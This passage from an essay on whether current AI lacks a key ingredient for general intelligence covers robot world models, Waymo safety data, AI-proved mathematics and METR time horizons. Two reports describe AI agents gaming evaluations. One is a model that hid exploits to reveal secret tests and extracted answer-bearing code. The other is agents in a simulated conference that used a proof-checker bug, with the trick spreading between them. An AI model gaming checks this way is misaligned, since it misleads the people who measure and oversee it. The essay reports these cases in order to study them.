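| Moving the gripper to a position | about $10^{20}$ |
| Doing so while holding an object | about $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Getting round an obstacle | about $10^{21}$ |
| Pushing an object towards a target | about $10^{22}$ |

The obstacle result depended on a change in training. Small models often beat large ones at this task at first, when Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions. This could have looked like a limit of the whole approach, but larger models did reliably better after the researchers extended the predictions to ten steps in the last phase of training and added sharper images.

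This bears on LeCun's argument about compounding errors. Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, list the build-up of errors over long predictions as a limitation of V-JEPA 2. So the problem isn't unique to language models, and in this case more training on long predictions reduced it.

The largest RoboJEPA, controlling a real arm and given only a photograph of the final goal, grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. Zholus and colleagues also ran π0.5, a leading policy that takes written instructions, which scored 5% on grasping, 0% on lifting and 53% on pick-and-place. They warn against a direct comparison because the two systems were trained differently and receive their goals in different forms.

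π0.5 scored zero on lifting, even though a robot can't pick an object up and place it elsewhere without lifting it. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" is rare in the model's robot data. If so, the model could make the movement but didn't connect it with the instruction, and a test of lifting alone would have wrongly suggested that the model lacked a basic physical skill.

These planners may also be weak partly because of how they score candidate movements. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, replaced the distance to the goal with an estimate of how likely the goal is, given the movements. On a real robot arm, this raised successes from 60 to 85 in 100 trials when the goal was a photograph, and the system completed 94 with typed instructions. They also applied the new score to an existing navigation model without retraining it. Planning with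 the new score was as accurate as the original planner and took a fortieth of the time, so the model already contained the information and the old planner was slow to extract it.

### Robot policies built on language and vision models

The main alternative to planning with a JEPA is the vision-language-action model. Developers start with a model that has learned from text and images, then train it on robot recordings to output motor commands. If this works well enough, a robot may not need a separate world model.

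*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the July version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, which can walk a humanoid across a room to put a watering can on a shelf and can tie knots with a five-fingered hand. A smaller version typically adapts to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. Parada gives no success rates and says that speed and precision must still improve to match human dexterity.

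凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives figures for the November version, Gemini Robotics 2.5. Its success rate was 93% at closing a toolbox, 75% at taking down a hanging cup, and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, compared with 0%, 29% and 0% for an earlier model. On a Mercedes production line, it succeeded 96% of the time. One reader commented that the other 4% is what matters on an assembly line. At that rate, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would fail on 40.

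Success rates from different laboratories are hard to compare, as the results for π0.5 show:

| Test | π0.5 | Competing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Four real-robot tasks, *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) | 65.0% | 78.8% |
| Seven real-robot tasks, *LM-X* (2026) | 36.4% | 73.5% |
| One-armed tasks, *Colosseum V2* (2026) | 21.2% | 29.2% |
| Two-armed tasks, *Colosseum V2* | 12.6% | 44.5% |

In the first two rows, the competing policy is the one the researchers were introducing. In the last two, it is ACT, a much smaller network trained for the task. ACT did better under normal conditions, but π0.5 did better when the testers changed features such as lighting, colours or object size. Broad training seems to have made π0.5 more robust but somewhat less skilled.

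Comparisons within a single test are more useful. On 50 simulated kitchen tasks, *World Dreamer v5-lite* reports 80.8% success on simple tasks the model had trained on, 60.0% on familiar tasks with several parts, and 30.6% on unfamiliar tasks with several parts. A person who can open a drawer and pick up a spoon can usually fetch a spoon from a drawer without practising the combination. The drop on unfamiliar tasks is probably the best evidence in these experiments that something is wrong with how robots learn, though it comes from one model with limited training data.

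Argon can also control a robot arm through a harness, which Rao describes as software that draws a grid of coordinates on the camera image and offers commands such as "grasp" and "place until contact". With these, Argon stood a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin in it. Ordinary control software handled the continuous movement, and Argon only had to decide what to do next. Rao reports only demonstrations, so it isn't clear how often Argon fails at such tasks. Argon scores 87% on ERQA, a set of questions about physical and spatial problems. That counts against the view that language models learn almost nothing about physical situations, at least once they train on images too.

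### Waymo

Self-driving cars have been used far more than any of these robots. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

These are Waymo's own calculations, and they depend on adjustments such as its assumption that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million miles up to 2024. The study found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable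 crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but did worse than them in Austin.

The human benchmark excludes freeways, so none of this shows how safe Waymo's cars are there. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars had entered a section of Route 101 closed for construction. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

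LeCun's comparison with the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours is about both reliability and speed of learning. Waymo has largely answered the point about reliability. Its driverless system, built by known methods, is now much safer than the average human driver on the streets where it operates, and the average driver is a higher standard than a teenager who has just passed a driving test.

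It hasn't answered the second. Twenty hours of driving at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles, whereas Waymo compares the distance its cars have driven to more than 300 human lifetimes of driving. This comparison overstates the gap, because the cars could already drive before they covered most of those miles. But Google started the project in 2009. A teenager can also drive in a town they have never seen, whereas analysts caution that the cars in the safety data travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

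The construction-site incidents also suggest slow learning. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective steps by Waymo, but the problem returned within six months. Most learner drivers need only one explanation of what a row of cones across the road means. Human drivers also enter closed work zones, so the incidents alone don't show that Waymo's cars do it more often per mile than people do.

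### Why robots still lag behind people

One explanation is that robots have too little data. Zholus and colleagues collected 6,692 hours of recordings, less than half the time a four-year-old has been awake. Their fitted curve puts the largest model within about 3% of the floor $E$. They conclude that a larger model alone won't help much, so further progress will probably need more varied recordings.

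That floor depends on the model and its training as well as the data, though. It fell when they changed the training to cover longer predictions, and they report that an earlier version of the encoder had not scaled predictably. Watching more video probably won't be enough either. V-JEPA 2 was trained on some 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and it still failed in three out of four attempts to grasp a box. When Assran and colleagues increased the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million, average accuracy on six recognition tasks rose by one percentage point. If data is the bottleneck, robots mainly need more experience of acting, including the feel of an object starting to slip.

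Hardware is a weaker explanation for poor performance on the simple tasks. People recorded much of the training data by operating the same kinds of arm remotely, so the arms can physically pick up a box. A human operator can compensate for a clumsy gripper, which confirms that better control would help. Hardware matters more for fast or delicate work, and for how quickly companies can gather data. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, which include many of the bodies Google's software might run on.

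AI research may also be missing a good way to represent several possible futures. RoboJEPA predicts a single outcome. If a cup is equally likely to fall left or right, a prediction halfway between the two has the same average error as either one, so the model may expect something that never happens. Ignoring irrelevant detail doesn't solve this, because a robot trying to catch the cup needs to know both possibilities. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a JEPA that predicts probabilities, but researchers have studied it only in theory and toy experiments. Video generators already produce varied futures, though with much more computation, so the solution could be a new combination of existing methods.

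The ability to divide a long task into stages may also be missing. People did this for V-JEPA 2. Gemini Robotics 2 already has a partial substitute, a language model that plans tasks lasting several minutes, tracks the robot's progress and retries failed steps. LeCun proposed using a hierarchy of learned world models for this instead.

Too little experience and immature methods explain the evidence so far better than one missing mechanism does. Training on longer predictions, a better scoring rule and a newer policy each produced large gains within about a year. But this doesn't explain why people need so much less experience. Vast amounts of robot data might make up for the lack of a human learning mechanism that nobody has discovered, just as trillions of words may do for language models. The robots would then work, but we still wouldn't know what the mechanism was.

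### Whether AGI needs physical skill

A person who is paralysed from the neck down can still run a company or do physics, so general intelligence doesn't require control of a body. Genewein and colleagues compare AI with people on cognitive tasks, and a system without a robot body could meet that standard. Whether software alone could meet OpenAI's economic definition depends on how much economic value is assigned to the work of nurses, builders and cooks. ARC Prize's standard covers any skill a human can acquire, which seems to include physical ones.

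Understanding the physical world is harder to leave out of a definition of AGI than having a body. A paralysed person knows that a full glass will spill if someone tilts it, and can tell a helper how to move a wardrobe down a narrow staircase. An AI system could be tested in a similar way, by having it direct a person who wears a headset and follows its instructions literally. If it did well at repairs in houses it had never seen, its lack of a robot body would be a poor reason to deny that it was an AGI. A system that kept giving instructions no one could carry out would lack an ordinary part of human cognition, even if it was very good at mathematics.

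## Mathematical discoveries and the test of new concepts

AI systems have gone further beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics than in any other subject. That makes mathematics a good place to test the claim that they can recombine concepts people have invented but can't form new ones. If this is true and an AGI has to form new concepts, at least one piece is missing.

### The abstraction barrier

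Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the "abstraction barrier" and credit it to Alexander Lerchner, a member of their team. Current models learn mainly from text, in which people have already turned the world into words and symbols. A model may combine those symbols faster and more widely than any person could, but according to the hypothesis it stays within the concepts those symbols express. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover basic concepts, because somebody has to experience the physical world and connect it to the symbols.

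The report illustrates this with a thought experiment about a model trained on as much text as a present-day model, but with only the science known before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Present models can use the concept of force only because people worked it out and wrote it down.

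That is plausible, but no person could have done it either. More than two centuries of other people's work separate Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that whole societies took millennia to form our present concepts. A fairer test would give many copies of the model access to laboratories, let them read each other's results, and train each generation on the work of the last. Nobody knows how far they would get. Experiments take time, so progress would be slow whatever the model's design.

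Genewein and colleagues present the barrier as a possible obstacle between AGI and superintelligence that might hold any single system near human level. Their standard for AGI is the median human, who has never invented a concept as basic as force, so a system could meet it without crossing the barrier. Demis Hassabis sets a much higher standard, which almost every human would fail. In February 2026 he proposed training a language model only on material from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. 科技日报's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026) reports that he considers this a test of general AI.

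In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), also of Google DeepMind, is more specific about the missing mechanism. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation, which may involve assumptions that nobody has made before. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. Einstein had too little data to arrive at general relativity by induction, and he couldn't deduce its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy grants that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. He thinks a system needs two things to find the assumptions itself: a physically consistent world model in which it can run thought experiments, and some way to turn what it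 observes into axioms.

### The results of 2026

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find the proof, which shows that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

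OpenAI followed this on October 6 with 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9%. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computation on average. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays the company's statement that almost all of the results came from one agent given one prompt, so they didn't require thousands of agents.

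On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the steps with several proof checkers. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on November 20.

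Three days later Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which formulas have shortcuts. For a square table of numbers with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a table $A$ with $n$ rows and columns, the permanent is

$$\operatorname{perm}(A) = \sum_{\pi} a_{1\pi(1)}\, a_{2\pi(2)} \cdots a_{n\pi(n)}$$

Here $\pi$ assigns a different column to each row, so each term multiplies $n$ entries, one from every row and every column, and the sum runs over all $n!$ ways of choosing them. The determinant has the same terms, but half of them carry a minus sign, which makes a fast method possible. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent has no comparably fast method. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains that any scheme of additions and multiplications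 for the permanent needs at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ operations. Any fixed power $n^k$ equals $2^{k\log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows $k \log n$ for every $k$, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. One might suspect that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer could reach by trying a great many candidates. But counterexamples make up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

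These results show that language models can do more than repeat or lightly edit solutions from their training data. They don't refute the abstraction barrier, because a new proof can rely entirely on existing concepts. Testing the barrier requires checking whether the proofs introduce new concepts.

### Where the ideas came from

Henry Yuen has described an AI proof of a theorem that he had wanted to prove himself. The theorem concerns games in which two separated players share entangled quantum particles and answer a referee's questions. If the players can't win one round with certainty, their chance of winning every round should shrink as more rounds are played at the same time, and the question is how fast. Yuen proved a slow rate of decline in 2016 but left the conjectured exponential rate open. GPT-5.5 made little progress when he tried it on the problem about a month before the AI proof.

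Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the successful proof starts where his own paper stopped. It gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that he thinks specialists in operator theory and functional analysis probably already know between them. So people contributed the question, the first part of the argument and very likely the tools, and the model found that the tools would work there.

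Roman Sauer had a similar experience with two problems. A favourite trick of his replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of moving systems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" used the trick and two papers built on it. He calls the solutions "deeply creative", although a central ingredient came from his own work. He also repeats a saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

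If that saying is true, much of human mathematics is also recombination. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, makes the same point with a joke in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). He says AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well, then admits he is kidding.

Two other results from October are harder to classify. One was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have real part 1/2, and the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that the proof includes a new sieve, a tool for filtering whole numbers, but that the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had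 imagined a proof of this result that didn't also prove the full hypothesis. If the manuscript's description is accurate, a modest new tool was enough to prove a result that experts had thought was out of reach.

The other result settles whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians already knew the answer for whole numbers and hoped to extend it to fractions using a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among them, but nobody could find one. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula, which looks more like a change of approach than a new use for an old one. The proof also relies on two other new results from the same release.

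In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. According to 科技日报, the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calls this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He adds that it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, and that Einstein's discoveries were of another kind.

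It is less clear what people contributed to the Navier–Stokes solution. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were working on the problem at the same time as OpenAI, had built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the strategy as well as the problem.

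Nobody can yet say whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains a new concept. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran past 250,000 pages. So although the proof is the most famous result of the year, it is among the least informative about the abstraction barrier, at least until someone understands it.

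"New concept" has no agreed meaning in mathematics, which is part of the difficulty. Mathematicians define every concept in terms of earlier ones, so in a formal sense the whole subject is recombination. A group, one of the most important ideas in algebra, is a set with an operation that obeys a few short rules. Mathematicians could have written down those rules long before anyone did, and the achievement was to notice how many problems they simplify. A better test of a new concept may be whether other people, or other AI systems, find that they need it. Someone could search the 17 million lines for definitions that are missing from Lean's existing library but that large parts of the proof depend on. If such definitions exist and mathematicians start using them elsewhere, it will be hard to argue that the abstraction barrier holds in mathematics.

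In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 October results, and expects that mathematicians who understood these ideas could do many new things with them. He may be using "idea" more broadly than Lerchner uses "concept". A clever use of a known tool is an idea in the ordinary sense, and most published mathematics contains only ideas of this kind.

### Models trained on old text

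A more direct test is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery itself. Several groups have begun to do this.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it observations that physicists of the time could have made, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it a substantial hint by describing the thought experiment about a lift that later helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. It didn't develop the idea, and it failed most of the tests. According to 科技日报, which draws on a report in *Nature*, the model mostly imitated the language of its sources without grasping how the phenomena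 were related.

The near miss is weak evidence either way. A reader who knows about light quanta will notice one promising sentence among many poor ones, but a physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to pick it out.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model, with 13 billion weights, on text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable each one was according to the model. Events after 1930 were more improbable, and the improbability rose most sharply for events in the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. They also propose to test such models on later inventions, including the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the computing machine that Alan Turing described in 1936.

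In another experiment, Levine and colleagues asked models trained on pre-1931 text to write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. They put a few example programs in the prompt and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The models solved at least some problems, so a model can do a little with a concept missing from its training text if someone demonstrates the concept first. But the abstraction barrier concerns concepts that nobody has demonstrated, so this result doesn't show that a model can cross it.

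Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Levine and colleagues describe models of this kind as free of contamination by construction, which is true only if the texts are dated correctly. Archives contain wrong dates, and scanning can mix material from different periods. A 1960 reprint with a modern preface, for example, might be catalogued under the year of the original edition. The 1930 model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

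Leaks of this kind matter most when a model succeeds. If a model with a 1911 cutoff produced the equations of general relativity, its developers would have to show that its training data contained no later textbook. Leaked knowledge can't explain a failure, but the model's size or training might. GPT-3 had 13 times as many weights as the 1930 model, and the systems that proved theorems in 2026 were also trained with reinforcement learning on large numbers of problems. A fair test would need a historical model of similar size with similar training, and it isn't clear where the text would come from, or who could write the practice problems without drawing on modern knowledge. So far, these experiments show only that small historical models don't make great discoveries, as most people would have expected.

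Mullainathan and his colleagues avoided the problem of leaks by testing a model on simulated data. They gave it many planetary systems that obey Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravitation. It produced a different wrong law for each system.

This can happen because good predictions don't require the right law. A planet on a circular orbit stays at the same distance from its star, so any formula that gives the correct force at that distance will predict its motion perfectly. Only someone who wants a single law for all the systems has a reason to reject the separate formulas. The experiment shows a limit of training on prediction alone, since one could add that preference to the training or give the data to a current agent that can write programs and compare candidate laws. It is still evidence against the hope that accurate prediction automatically produces the concepts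 a physicist would use.

### What checkable proofs leave out

Proofs are an unusually favourable case for AI. A proof checker can determine definitively whether each attempt is correct, with very little computation, so agents can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. Developers can also use the checker's results as rewards, and mathematicians have written down most of what they know. A new theory in biology, by comparison, might take years to test, and the first results could be wrong because of a faulty instrument.

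The AI system is also given a fully stated problem. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts still have to make sure the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. That can be a small job, since the formal statement of the 7/8 result is nine lines long. But people wrote the original question, and decades of discussion had established that it was worth answering. The same is true of the other problems in djbinder's top 100, since the list includes only problems that papers had already discussed. None of these results tests whether an AI system can choose a good question.

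They also reveal little about building theories. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) calls the proof of his second-best theorem "shockingly easy", a few pages of ordinary algebra once the preliminaries are right. The hard part was arriving at those preliminaries. An AI system given the finished definitions and asked for the theorem would have skipped most of what Bessis contributed.

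DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, arguing that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their own work. They regard the October release as pollution because its hundreds of unreadable proofs compete for limited human attention. Their objection is mostly to how OpenAI published the results, and it doesn't show that AI systems can't explain mathematics. Gasarch mentions that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of one of the October proofs and got one. The same approach has so far not worked for the Riemann proof.

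### Benchmarks of invention

Several groups want to measure invention more directly. Epoch AI, for example, has built a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems. *FrontierMath* explains that earlier AI solutions to open problems were hard to interpret because nobody knew how much they mattered or how hard people had tried before. *About FrontierMath* says the benchmark therefore sorts its problems into tiers of significance, with advice from a board of mathematicians. This is better than counting theorems, though people still choose the problems.

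Mullainathan suggests that tests of scientific theories should reward simplicity and breadth of explanation as well as accurate predictions. The model with a separate law of gravity for each planetary system could score well on prediction but would do badly on simplicity and breadth. ARC Prize also plans a test of the "invention gap".

Genewein and colleagues think fixed benchmarks will stop being useful too quickly, and propose open-ended goals such as general scientific progress. An AI system can't reach such a goal by memorising answers, because none exist. But success is rare and takes a long time to recognise, so developers would get slow, noisy feedback. Automatic scoring is faster, but agents may find a way round it. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker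 let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to the others. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. If this can happen with proofs, where the standard of success is exact, a test of whether an idea is original or important will be much easier to cheat.

One open problem in mathematics, P versus NP, comes close to requiring a new method. It is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every possible group.

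The problem is unusual because theorists have proved that some families of techniques can't solve it. Suppose every computer had an oracle, an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others. So any argument that would work equally well with every oracle must fail, which rules out many standard methods. Other known methods avoid this obstacle, so a solution wouldn't necessarily need a new concept, but easy combinations of existing techniques are unlikely to work.

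Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the problem needs new techniques which AI "won't come up with on its own". Even after the Riemann proof, he advised readers not to expect a solution soon. He is an expert on this question, but he acknowledges that he has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he thought it was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and within five years it was finding proofs itself.

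If AI systems keep failing to solve P versus NP, that will be weak evidence about the abstraction barrier, because people have also failed to solve it for more than fifty years. A solution with a readable proof would be much more informative, since mathematicians could see whether it used a method they already had.

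## What AI systems do and fail to do at work

Most jobs have nothing like a proof checker. Employees often have to work out what the task is, find the information they need and judge when the result is good enough. Their managers may not learn for months whether that judgement was right. Evidence from work therefore covers some abilities that mathematics doesn't test, though it is harder to interpret.

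### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI agents in units of human working time. It pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the professionals take. Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

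To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results. One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file:

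| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

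Mythos Preview is the latest model in the file, and its 50% horizon could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is still doubling every 3.6 months.

The trend is more trustworthy than the individual figures. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and the other times were estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about the human times changes the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the time horizon is also harder at some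 lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Cheating can make the measurement unreliable. In its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model hid exploits in its submissions to reveal one task's secret tests and, in another task, extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert gives Sol's horizon as about 11 hours if these runs count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures reliable.

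### The gap between 50% and 80%

Employers rarely want a worker who succeeds only half the time. For Mythos Preview, the two horizons imply that $\beta$ is about 0.8, and extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of under four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The calculation still shows how a model can complete some two-day tasks yet need supervision on ten-minute ones.

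A model with a 50% success rate may always complete half the tasks and always fail the rest, or it may have an even chance of completing each one. METR found a mixture when it tested GPT-5 on tasks close to the model's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Failing a task sometimes is weaker evidence of a missing piece than failing it every time. If a model succeeds half the time and a program can recognise a correct result, four independent attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success, using only known parts. Repetition doesn't help with a task the model always fails, so a missing piece could be the cause there. Of 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. The model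 could therefore do the other ten, about half of the 19, but not consistently.

METR finds that the 80% and 50% horizons have grown at similar rates, and the best 80% horizon in the table rose from 49 minutes to 3.1 hours in five months. This is some evidence that reliability doesn't need a mechanism that nobody has found, because if it did, the 80% horizon might have stalled while the 50% horizon kept growing. But the ratio between the two horizons hasn't clearly shrunk, so a model that can sometimes do week-long tasks will probably still be unreliable on tasks that take a day.

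### Messier work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program can score them. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

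In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. According to OpenAI figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, when the company's researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful ones needed at least one human intervention.

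OpenAI published a second report in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, relays its finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. The coding result is some evidence against the idea that agents fail mainly where nobody can check the answer, because a computer can test whether such code works and how fast it runs.

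In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate time horizons for real work. At 80% success, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

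The true gap is probably smaller than these ratios. METR times people who are new to the project, and an employee who already knows the code might finish the same task much faster. Some real requests are also impossible to complete as written, which Naam lists among critics' objections. If 15 requests in 100 are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20 are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any task length. But neither objection explains why the real-work horizon grew so slowly.

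### Computer use and office work

Results on office benchmarks vary widely. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it, taking about 40 minutes per task, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that popular models scored below 25% in July on a University of California, Berkeley, test of job tasks from more than 50 industries.

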